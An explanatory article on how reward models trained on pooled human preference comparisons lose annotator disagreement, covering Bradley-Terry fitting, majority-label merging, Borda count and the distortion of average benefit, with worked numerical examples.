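# How pooled preference data hide contested questions from reward models

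## How does a reward model learn from people's comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, usually a chatbot's response to a user. It learns from preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt (the user's message) and picks the better one. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

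The comparisons usually come from many annotators, and developers pool them, so one score per response has to fit everyone's choices. This does little harm on a question of spelling. But when people want opposite things, the pooled score can look as decisive as it does anywhere else, and it doesn't show that they disagreed. Researchers have tried to recover the disagreement by predicting a spread of scores, training on the share of votes each response received, and modelling individual annotators.

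### What an annotator does

Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of what is hard to specify, in which a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, suggests a single run-through, and tells the user that it is fine to rest. Lambert uses the two replies to illustrate style, but they would also make a typical preference comparison, and two sensible annotators could easily choose differently.

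Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes a five-point scale, used by some developers, that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Anthropic still reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training, as other developers have done. The reward model therefore receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no record of how strong the preference was or who the annotator was. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

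### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions by attaching a small final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. The model reads the prompt and a response together, and the number is the response's score, written r.

Scores and choices meet in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

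P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. When the margin is 0, the model predicts that annotators will choose A 50% of the time. At a margin of 1.39 it predicts 80%, because e^1.39 is about 4 and odds of four to one are equivalent to a probability of 80%. The prediction is 90% at 2.2 and 99% at 4.6, so a large margin represents a confident preference. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction.

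Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the model incurs a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the margin in favour of A is 1.39. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.2, or 1.61, if the annotator chose B. If a hundred annotators compare the same two responses and eighty choose A, the average loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0. At a margin of 3 it is still 0.65, because the loss is very large for the twenty who chose B. The average is lowest, at 0.50, when the margin is 1.39 and the predicted share choosing A matches the recorded 80%. Real datasets often contain only one comparison of a given pair, so the model has to rely on what it learned from similar prompts.

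The 80% in this example could arise in two ways. Each annotator might choose A four times out of five, or four fifths of the annotators might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Both situations produce the same proportion of choices, and therefore the same margin. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the first, with a single underlying reward function and random variation in people's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, list two ways people break this assumption. Annotators differ from one another, and preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different feature of the responses decides each comparison.

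### From scores to a chatbot

Once the reward model is trained, the chatbot responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

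The reward model only approximates what people want, so developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from where it started. They maximise the average score minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Raheja and Pochhi state the exact solution to this problem. The ideal chatbot takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

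Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and the margin is 1.39, from the 80% vote above. With β at 1, the ideal chatbot gives A four times as often as B, which happens to match the annotators. With β at 0.5 it gives A sixteen times as often, and with β at 0.1 about a million times as often, so a weak penalty turns a four-to-one vote into near unanimity. With no penalty, the ideal chatbot always gives the top-scoring response. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts responses in the same direction. Raheja and Pochhi note that Xiao and colleagues named this effect preference collapse and found that it most affects groups with little presence in the preference data.

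Some developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), writes the score in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it pools annotators in the same way as a reward model does.

### Human comparisons in late 2026

People no longer supply all the comparisons. Lambert estimated in 2026 that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but are systematically biased. He does not expect AI labels to replace human ones completely, and he reports that companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage.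 Outsiders do not know how the developers of the latest models mix the two. As of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outside researchers have only a handful of public datasets for studying disagreement.

Scoring rubrics are a newer alternative to preference comparisons. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, which an AI model uses to grade each response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers software can't check, unlike much of mathematics and code. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The first item on the checklist is whether the response names exactly five, and a later one is whether the language is engaging. Few would dispute the count, but people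 have more room to disagree about what is engaging, and somebody still has to decide what goes on the checklist.

### Hidden context

The reward model sees only a prompt and a response, but the annotator's choice may depend on much other information, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. The paper writes the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The recorded rate of preference for a over b is then the share of hidden contexts in which u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting as half.

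Preference data can omit the circumstances that affect a choice. An annotator comparing two recipes may want the twenty-minute one on a Tuesday and the slow one on a Sunday, but the dataset doesn't record the day.

One dataset can contain comparisons made under different objectives. In one part of Anthropic's public preference data, annotators looked for helpful responses, and in another they looked for harmless ones. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a response with clear instructions may be preferred under the first objective and rejected under the second. When developers merge the parts, the reward model is trained on both judgments without any label showing which objective each was based on.

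People may also disagree because they have different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little from this, far less than the students who depend on the grant lose. If 80% of customers are high-income, as in the paper's illustration, and each group is unanimous, 80% of votes favour a response that leaves out the grant. A reward model fitted to that pair alone would again learn a margin of 1.39.

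The last source is noisy judgement. A tired annotator might misjudge which of two long summaries is more accurate, and judge differently after a rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this momentary error as another hidden variable, added to the annotator's fixed underlying opinion.

A reward model has to combine people's comparisons into a single ranking. It provably does this by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each is preferred to the others.

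### Contested questions

Hidden context includes more than disagreement between people, and any part of it can split a vote. A contested question is a narrower case, a prompt on which people hold stable and opposed views of which response is better. Suppose a user asks whether to charge a grown-up son rent for living at home, and annotators compare a response that advises charging him with one that advises against it. Some will prefer the first and others the second, and most would choose the same way next month. The question is still contested if 80% prefer one response, as long as the other 20% consistently prefer the other.

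Stability matters in this definition because people's preferences can change. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, says that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Three other things can split a vote even when people have no lasting disagreement.

A slip is a choice that the annotator would take back on a second look, such as a click on the wrong button. In a near-tie, the responses differ too little for the choice to mean much. ChatGPT once showed Lambert two replies so similar that he reprints them as an example of noisy preference data. An annotator who can't record indifference has to pick one anyway, and across many annotators the picks split about evenly. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties as a third outcome, but this can only help where annotators could record a tie.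 Annotators can also misunderstand a prompt. If a user asks for the rules of football, an American and a Spaniard may prefer different responses without disagreeing about anything, and the split would vanish if the prompt named the game.

All of these look the same in the binary record. A six-to-four split among ten annotators over the son's rent produces the same data as the same split over two nearly identical paragraphs.

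### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of responses because it has seen too little data. If eight out of ten annotators prefer A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider population that prefers A is about 44% to 97%. With 800 out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to about 77% to 82%. More comparisons reduce this uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic.

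More votes do not reduce the second kind of uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between people. However many people vote on the rent question, about a fifth will still prefer B. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive their Borda result for unlimited data, so a small sample does not cause the pooling they describe. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, after the Latin for dice, but the name fits badly here because the dissenters' choices are not random. They look random only when the model has no information about who is choosing. Recording each annotator's identity or the instructions each one followed could therefore reduce this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave similar advice in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the same work, suggesting that when a model predicts a wide spread of scores, developers go back to the data and try to represent more of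 the hidden context.

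## Why does a reward model look confident where annotators were split?

A reward model often looks confident about a contested question because its training data no longer shows that people disagreed. Developers lose some of the disagreement when they choose annotators, some when they collect only one vote per pair of responses, and more when they merge several votes into a single label. Keeping every vote helps less than theory suggests. In the main experiment on the subject, reward models trained on every vote were about as decisive on pairs where annotators had split as on pairs where they had agreed.

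### Who votes, and how many

A developer can lose disagreement before collecting any data by hiring people who agree with its own staff. When OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, it tested applicants on ranking chatbot responses and flagging sensitive text. Its researchers labelled some of the test items and checked how often each applicant gave the same answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

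A test like this keeps out careless workers, but it can also keep out a careful applicant with minority views. Suppose six of 20 test pairs are contested, and an applicant disagrees with the researchers on those six but matches them on the rest. The applicant scores 70% and misses the cutoff, while someone who shares the researchers' opinions scores 100%. Even the contractors who passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

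Most preference datasets record a single vote per pair, which *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes as the convention. In Anthropic's public preference data, the worker who held the conversation also chose between the chatbot's replies, so nobody else voted on that pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked for disagreement between groups of annotators in four public datasets and had to set aside PRISM, a collection of conversations with people in 75 countries, because each conversation has one participant and no two people judge the same item.

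A single vote is still a fair sample of opinion. If 60% of people would choose A on a certain kind of question, about 60% of single votes on those questions will favour A, and a model trained on enough of them could learn the right margin. But the dataset doesn't show which pairs were divisive.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a reward model trained on binary choices predicts what a wider population would prefer. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response in 150 pairs from six datasets. The researchers compared these estimates with the predictions of an open reward model that was then the most downloaded on Hugging Face. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.80 on the 44 prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on the 106 prompts that allow several good answers. Whether the two responses were near-paraphrases made almost no difference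 (0.63 against 0.64), so near-ties don't seem to have caused the drop. The test is rough because it relies on three people's guesses about how others would vote.

### When several responses would do

A preference comparison asks which response is better, so it can't record that an annotator would have accepted either. To find out how much this leaves out, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and age bands to mark each of three AI responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Participants also gave a short reason for each judgment. The prompts drew on topics from Malaysian online discussions where a person's culture, religion or region might affect which answers seem acceptable. The final dataset has 107 prompts, with three participants for each.

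Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses had majority approval, meaning that at least two of three participants accepted them. If a rule kept only the most-approved response to each prompt, the response labelled A would win on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. Yet A had majority approval on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so C was nearly as acceptable as the others even though it would rarely win.

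Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be sensible, depending on which event the person asking has in mind. A comparison between the two would still produce a winner, even if every annotator accepted both.

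If every participant had accepted every response with 65% probability, regardless of the prompt, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore follows from how readily participants approved of responses in general, and it isn't evidence that particular prompts have several culturally grounded answers.

The count of winners is also sensitive to how ties were broken. Ties are common with three raters, and Chua and colleagues do not specify a tie-breaking rule. A won far more prompts than B with fewer total approvals (212 against 220), which could happen if ties went to the response listed first. The sample is too small to describe Malaysian opinion, and Chua and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also did not train a reward model, which would give the losing responses lower scores instead of deleting them. Still, participants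 often approved of a response that lost, and a dataset of winners would not record this.

### Merging the votes

Some developers collect several votes on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard practice to merge those votes into a majority label before training.

Annotators don't always produce a clear majority. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has four votes on each pair, two from ordinary crowd workers and two from people screened for expertise. Jha found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, so finding an expert majority requires a tie-breaking rule for half the dataset. When Jha recorded every such split as a tie, the experts and the crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. Under a rule that resolved splits in favour of A, then B, then a tie, the same votes gave opposite winners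 on 29.8% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Differences between expert and crowd labels can disappear in averages. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref once by the experts' labels and once by the crowd workers' labels, and got the same order both times. With ten chatbots over the same range of quality, Jha estimates an 86% chance that the two rankings would have differed. A reward model trains on the individual labels, so errors that cancel in a ranking may not cancel for the model, though Jha did not train one to check.

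Merging votes loses information even when there is a clear majority. Suppose five annotators compare two responses and three choose A. If the dataset keeps all five votes, the target is a 60% preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model matches it with a reward margin of 0.41. If the developer merges the votes first, the dataset records one win for A and none for B, so the target becomes 100%, which no finite margin can reach.

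| Margin in favour of A | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss with all five votes | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.01 | 0.01 |

When the reward model trains on all five votes, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, whereas with the majority label it keeps falling as the margin grows. Training changes the margin in proportion to the target minus the prediction. At a margin of 3, the model predicts 0.95. The five votes set the target at 0.60, so the difference is −0.35 and training lowers the margin. With the majority label the target is 1, so the difference is 0.05 and training still raises the margin. These increases get smaller as the margin grows but never reach zero.

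The effect carries over to the chatbot. With β at 1, the ideal chatbot from the earlier example would give A about 1.5 times as often as B if the margin were 0.41, and about 20 times as often if the margin were 3.

In practice, margins stop growing because developers stop training and because similar prompts with opposite majority labels push the margin in opposite directions. Majority voting weakens the second effect by making the labels on similar questions more one-sided. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response. Single votes would favour it on 60% of such questions, while the majority of five randomly chosen annotators would favour it on 68%, and the majority of fifteen on 79%. The matching margins are 0.41, 0.77 and 1.31. So a developer who pays for more annotators and then takes the majority ends up with a more confident reward model, although public opinion is as divided as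 before.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar problem in hate-speech detection. Its results on HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators classified each social media post, suggest that models trained on majority labels are overconfident at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. It is only a hypothesis that this extends to reward models, and the evidence covers one dataset and one family of models. With three annotators, a two-to-one split could also mean that one person misread the post.

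Some datasets leave out the most divisive pairs. The full version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has about 12,000 pairs with ratings from several annotators, but the published version has about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dataset's creators removed items with high disagreement during preprocessing. The creators also merged the annotators' scores for the remaining items in the public release. A reward model trained on the published set learns how large its margins should be from questions on which people mostly agreed, but developers also use it to score responses to questions on which people disagree.

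### What Zhang and colleagues measured

Zhang and colleagues could study the missing disagreement because the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 helped them obtain and release the individual annotations.

The two datasets measure preference differently. The 189 MultiPref annotators compared two responses directly, chose one or declared a tie, and noted whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 workers in the United States rated responses separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, with three to five workers on each pair. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other to get a preference, counting a gap of one point as slight and a gap of two or more as significant.

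Zhang and colleagues then looked for diverging preferences, meaning pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses, excluding those where everyone recorded either a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. HelpSteer2's lower overall rate doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators had more similar tastes, because they rated each response separately, which produces a tie whenever the two ratings are equal. Some of these splits will be mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues traced most of them to causes such as style and ambiguous prompts.

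For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote. Both models started from Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers tested them on 500 pairs kept out of training. For each pair, they recorded the model's predicted probability that people would prefer the response it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 0.5, and it measures how decisive the model is, whether or not the annotators agreed with its choice.

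For MultiPref, an agreed preference is a pair where no annotator chose the response that the majority rejected. An agreed tie is a pair that most annotators called a tie.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model trained on majority labels was as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every vote made the model less decisive on both, by about the same amount. Its prediction of 0.66 for pairs that split the annotators may not be far wrong, but it also predicted only 0.67 for pairs on which nobody dissented, so a developer couldn't use the margin to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

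The models did become less decisive when annotators agreed that two responses were tied. They had apparently learned something about when two responses are equally good, but not about when people hold opposite views on which is better.

The pattern is less clean in HelpSteer2, where Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on merged ratings to predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.22 when their preferences diverged and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The model was therefore somewhat less decisive when annotators split, but the gap was still well above the one for ties.

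Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a small margin could be used to detect disagreement between people. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and the one trained on every vote scored 0.44 and 0.49. Larger models were no better. On MultiPref, Skywork's open 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.49 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.40. A score below 0.5 means that margins were, if anything, slightly larger on the pairs that divided people. Models the team trained to predict a spread of scores did better than chance.

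A developer who checks only accuracy would see no reason to keep the separate votes. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels correctly predicted 66.3% of individual votes, compared with 64.8% for the model trained on all the individual votes.

### Why keeping every vote isn't enough

A split vote should reduce the margin, as in the table of losses above, if the model can set the margin for each pair independently of the others. But for a new pair, the model has no votes and has to predict the margin from the text.

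Suppose annotators compare long and short responses. Half the prompts ask for detailed instructions, and everyone prefers the long response. The other half are casual questions, and 60% prefer the long one. If the model has learned only that longer responses tend to win, it will assign the same margin to both halves. The best single margin matches the overall share of 80%, which is too low for the instructions and too high for the casual questions. With majority labels, the long response wins on every prompt, so the margin grows for both halves. Keeping all the votes therefore makes the model less confident in general, but doesn't teach it which prompts divided the annotators. The MultiPref averages follow the same pattern.

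Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A model with enough data could learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but MultiPref has only four votes per pair, which is a weak signal of whether people disagree. If opinion is split 60–40, four randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 16% of the time. If it is split 90–10, at least one of the four will dissent 34% of the time.

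Another limit remains however much data is collected, because a reward model gives a response the same score in every comparison. Suppose annotators compare a short answer, a long answer with spelling mistakes, and the same long answer with the mistakes corrected. They all prefer the corrected long answer to the uncorrected one. Half of them prefer the short answer to either long version, while the other half prefer either long version to the short one.

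No set of scores can match these votes, because the short answer would need the same score as each of the long ones, while the two long answers would need very different scores. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best compromise puts the corrected long answer 1.51 points above the uncorrected one, with the short answer halfway between them. The model is then underconfident on the comparison where everyone agrees, predicting 82%, and overconfident on the two where people are evenly split, predicting 68% on each, even though its training data contains every vote.

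Padmakumar and colleagues tried to give the reward model more direct information about which pairs are divisive. Their training data had only one vote per pair, so they used a language model to generate ten artificial votes for each. They changed the loss so that training pushed for a larger margin when the artificial voters agreed. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation with estimated public preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is modest and depends on a language model's guesses about how people would disagree.

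### AI judges

Many benchmarks replace human annotators with an AI judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. AI models also supply training comparisons, so a judge's tendencies can end up in a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the figure was 76.0%. The judge could declare ties, and it named a winner on only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The evidence from HelpSteer2 is weaker, because the judge named a winner less often when annotators diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

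A judge's choice of winner may also depend on things that have little to do with quality. Jha tested three open models from 2026, two from Qwen and one from Google, on MultiPref pairs. All three agreed more often with the majority of crowd workers than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, the models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

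A judge that picks a winner when annotators are split can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. In one MultiPref example, the user asks what to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other helps. On pairs like this, where annotators disagreed and only one response complied, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and declared a tie in the rest. When both responses were refusals, it tended to prefer one that offered a solution or suggested professional help over one that simply declined.

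The pattern was similar for ambiguous prompts. On a set of deliberately underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for these problems in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score chatbots on requests from real users. They used one of their models that predict a spread of scores to rank the prompts by how much people were likely to disagree about the responses, then read the top 5%, or 50 prompts. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, a chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost five times. This sample is small and was chosen for likely disagreement, so it does not show how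 much the overall WildBench rankings would change.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks use only prompts on which annotators largely agree. This would stop benchmarks from penalising chatbots that refuse or ask for clarification when people disagree about the best response. But, as with the pairs removed from HelpSteer2, the benchmarks would no longer test chatbots on the questions that divide people.

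## What does a single score stand for when annotators want different things?

When annotators disagree, a response's score reflects how often it beats other responses, averaged over annotators and over the responses it was compared with. The score doesn't measure how much people gain from the response, and a majority can prefer a different response to the top-scoring one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this link between scores and average win rates for reward models. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have since worked out many of its consequences.

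### The Borda count theorem

In an election with three candidates, Borda count gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. A candidate's points from a voter equal the number of rivals that the voter ranks lower, so the points can be counted from head-to-head comparisons alone. For reward models, the Borda count of a response a is its average rate of preference over all the responses b:

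BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The theorem states that a Bradley-Terry reward model scores response a higher than response b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). It concerns only the order of the scores. It assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the model can give any response any score.

Training adjusts a response's score until its total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its total recorded wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the response with more recorded wins must have the higher score.

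*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the balance between predicted and recorded wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what that balance means when the votes depend on hidden context. Halpern and colleagues also relax the first assumption by letting the responses come from any distribution, in which case responses that appear more often as opponents count for more in the average.

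### Three answers about the rent

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the parent who asks about charging an adult son rent. Answer A recommends market rent, B a small contribution, and C no rent. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest Borda count. With two points for a first place and one for a second, 100 annotators give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their pairwise preferences gives scores of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time.

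| Comparison | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points. The model underestimates A's share against B and overestimates it against C, so the errors cancel, and A's predicted shares add up to 120%, the same total as its recorded shares. No other set of scores fits the votes better.

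Without C in the data, the 60% vote for A would put its score 0.41 above B's, and the ideal chatbot (with β at 1) would produce A 1.5 times as often as B. With C in the data, it produces B about 1.4 times as often as A, even though no annotator ranked C first or changed their mind about A and B.

The outcome also depends on how often C appears. Under the more general version of the theorem, B scores higher than A when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses annotators compare, and lower when C makes up less. The developer's choice of which responses to show annotators can therefore decide a contested question.

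The same sensitivity affects chatbot rankings. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between anonymous chatbots and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such uneven sampling could give the top rank to a chatbot that is much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

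Merging the votes into majority labels changes the result again. A now wins both its comparisons, so it gets the top score. Halpern and colleagues point out that majority labels replace Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A developer may merge votes before training to remove noise, but doing so also changes the voting rule.

### Scores and average benefit

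A reward model's score can favour the response that does less good on average, although people often read the score as an estimate of average benefit to users. The college-admissions example gives no amounts, so suppose that information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to each low-income student and wastes attention worth 1 to each high-income student. If 20 of every 100 students are low-income, the total gain is 200 and the total loss is 80, an average benefit of 1.2 per student. But the 80–20 vote produces a margin of 1.39 against the information, so the reward model would penalise the response that does more good.

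Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which scores rank responses by average benefit. Disagreement about a response is the difference between its value to each person and its average value. If these differences follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses, the scores are in the right order, given a mild technical condition that rules out some unusual distributions. Momentary errors by tired annotators might fit this description. Disagreement about the Pell Grant information doesn't, because the differences are +8.8 for a fifth of students and −2.2 for the rest when the response includes it, and zero for everyone when it doesn't.

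A reward model can rank responses wrongly even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value response b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values response c at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model ranks b above a.

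Changing the training method can't, in general, reveal which response people value more on average. In one population, half the people value response b 3 points more than response a, and the other half value it 1 point less. In another, half value b 1 point more and half value it 3 points less. Response b is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but people in both split 50–50 when choosing between the responses. Any method that uses only these choices must rank the responses the same way in both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one.

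That proof assumes that each person always picks the response they value more. If people with weak preferences sometimes pick the other response, how often they do so gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang modeled this by giving each annotator a personal Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1. Let s be the log-odds that an annotator picks a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0. When s is 5, the annotator picks the response they value more 99.3% of the time.

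A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. When each annotator judges one pair and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, even with unlimited data. At s = 5 the limit is about 2.5. This is because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference produces only slightly more votes than a fairly strong one. A small group that cares a great deal about a response can then balance a large group that mildly dislikes it, and every vote splits 50–50 even though the response is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

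Borda count does worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, twice the unavoidable amount. At s = 5, they can guarantee only that it is at most about 6.4. These worst-case figures don't measure how much value a typical reward model loses.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the gap between Borda count and average value with an identity:

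BC(a) = average over z of F(u(a, z))

F converts u(a, z), the value of response a to an annotator with hidden context z, into the response's percentile in that annotator's ranking of all the responses. Borda count adds up these percentiles, whereas average value would add up u(a, z) itself. A percentile can't exceed 100%, however much the annotator cares.

If the values an annotator assigns to responses follow a bell curve, a response two standard deviations above the average is at the 98th percentile, and one four standard deviations above is at the 99.997th. The first two standard deviations add 48 percentage points, and the next two add only about 2.

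A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect on a trained model. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. Responses below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Responses from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still their own number. The response at 1 had the highest average value, but its Borda count works out to 0.55, the same as for the response at 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts. As a remedy, the paper proposes distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each response. It gave a wide spread to the responses that divided people.

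In the college example, this underweighting harms a minority with a lot at stake, because a low-income student who would miss out on college has the same influence as someone who would merely find the information interesting.

The same property can protect the majority. Suppose 5% of annotators are fanatics who would each gain 100 from a chatbot that promotes their cause, and everyone else would lose 1. The average benefit is about +4, so a rule that maximised the average would have the chatbot promote the cause. But the Bradley-Terry margin is −2.94, so the chatbot would mostly avoid promoting it. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

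The right reading depends on whether the strong preferences deserve the extra weight, and votes can't show that. It is reasonable to give more weight to a student who needs financial aid than to a fanatic because of what each stands to lose, but a preference comparison doesn't record those stakes.

### Compromises and near-copies

Recent papers that favour Borda count mostly list its merits rather than fully defend using it to train chatbots. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards broad acceptability. A response can win by doing reasonably well against many others, even if another response beats it in a direct comparison, and responses that provoke strong opposition fall in the ranking.

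The rent example shows why that can be attractive. Forty annotators rank the market rent last, and none rank the small contribution last. A family mediator might well choose the contribution too. The usual objection, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A chatbot could then give cautious answers to questions on which many users want a clear view.

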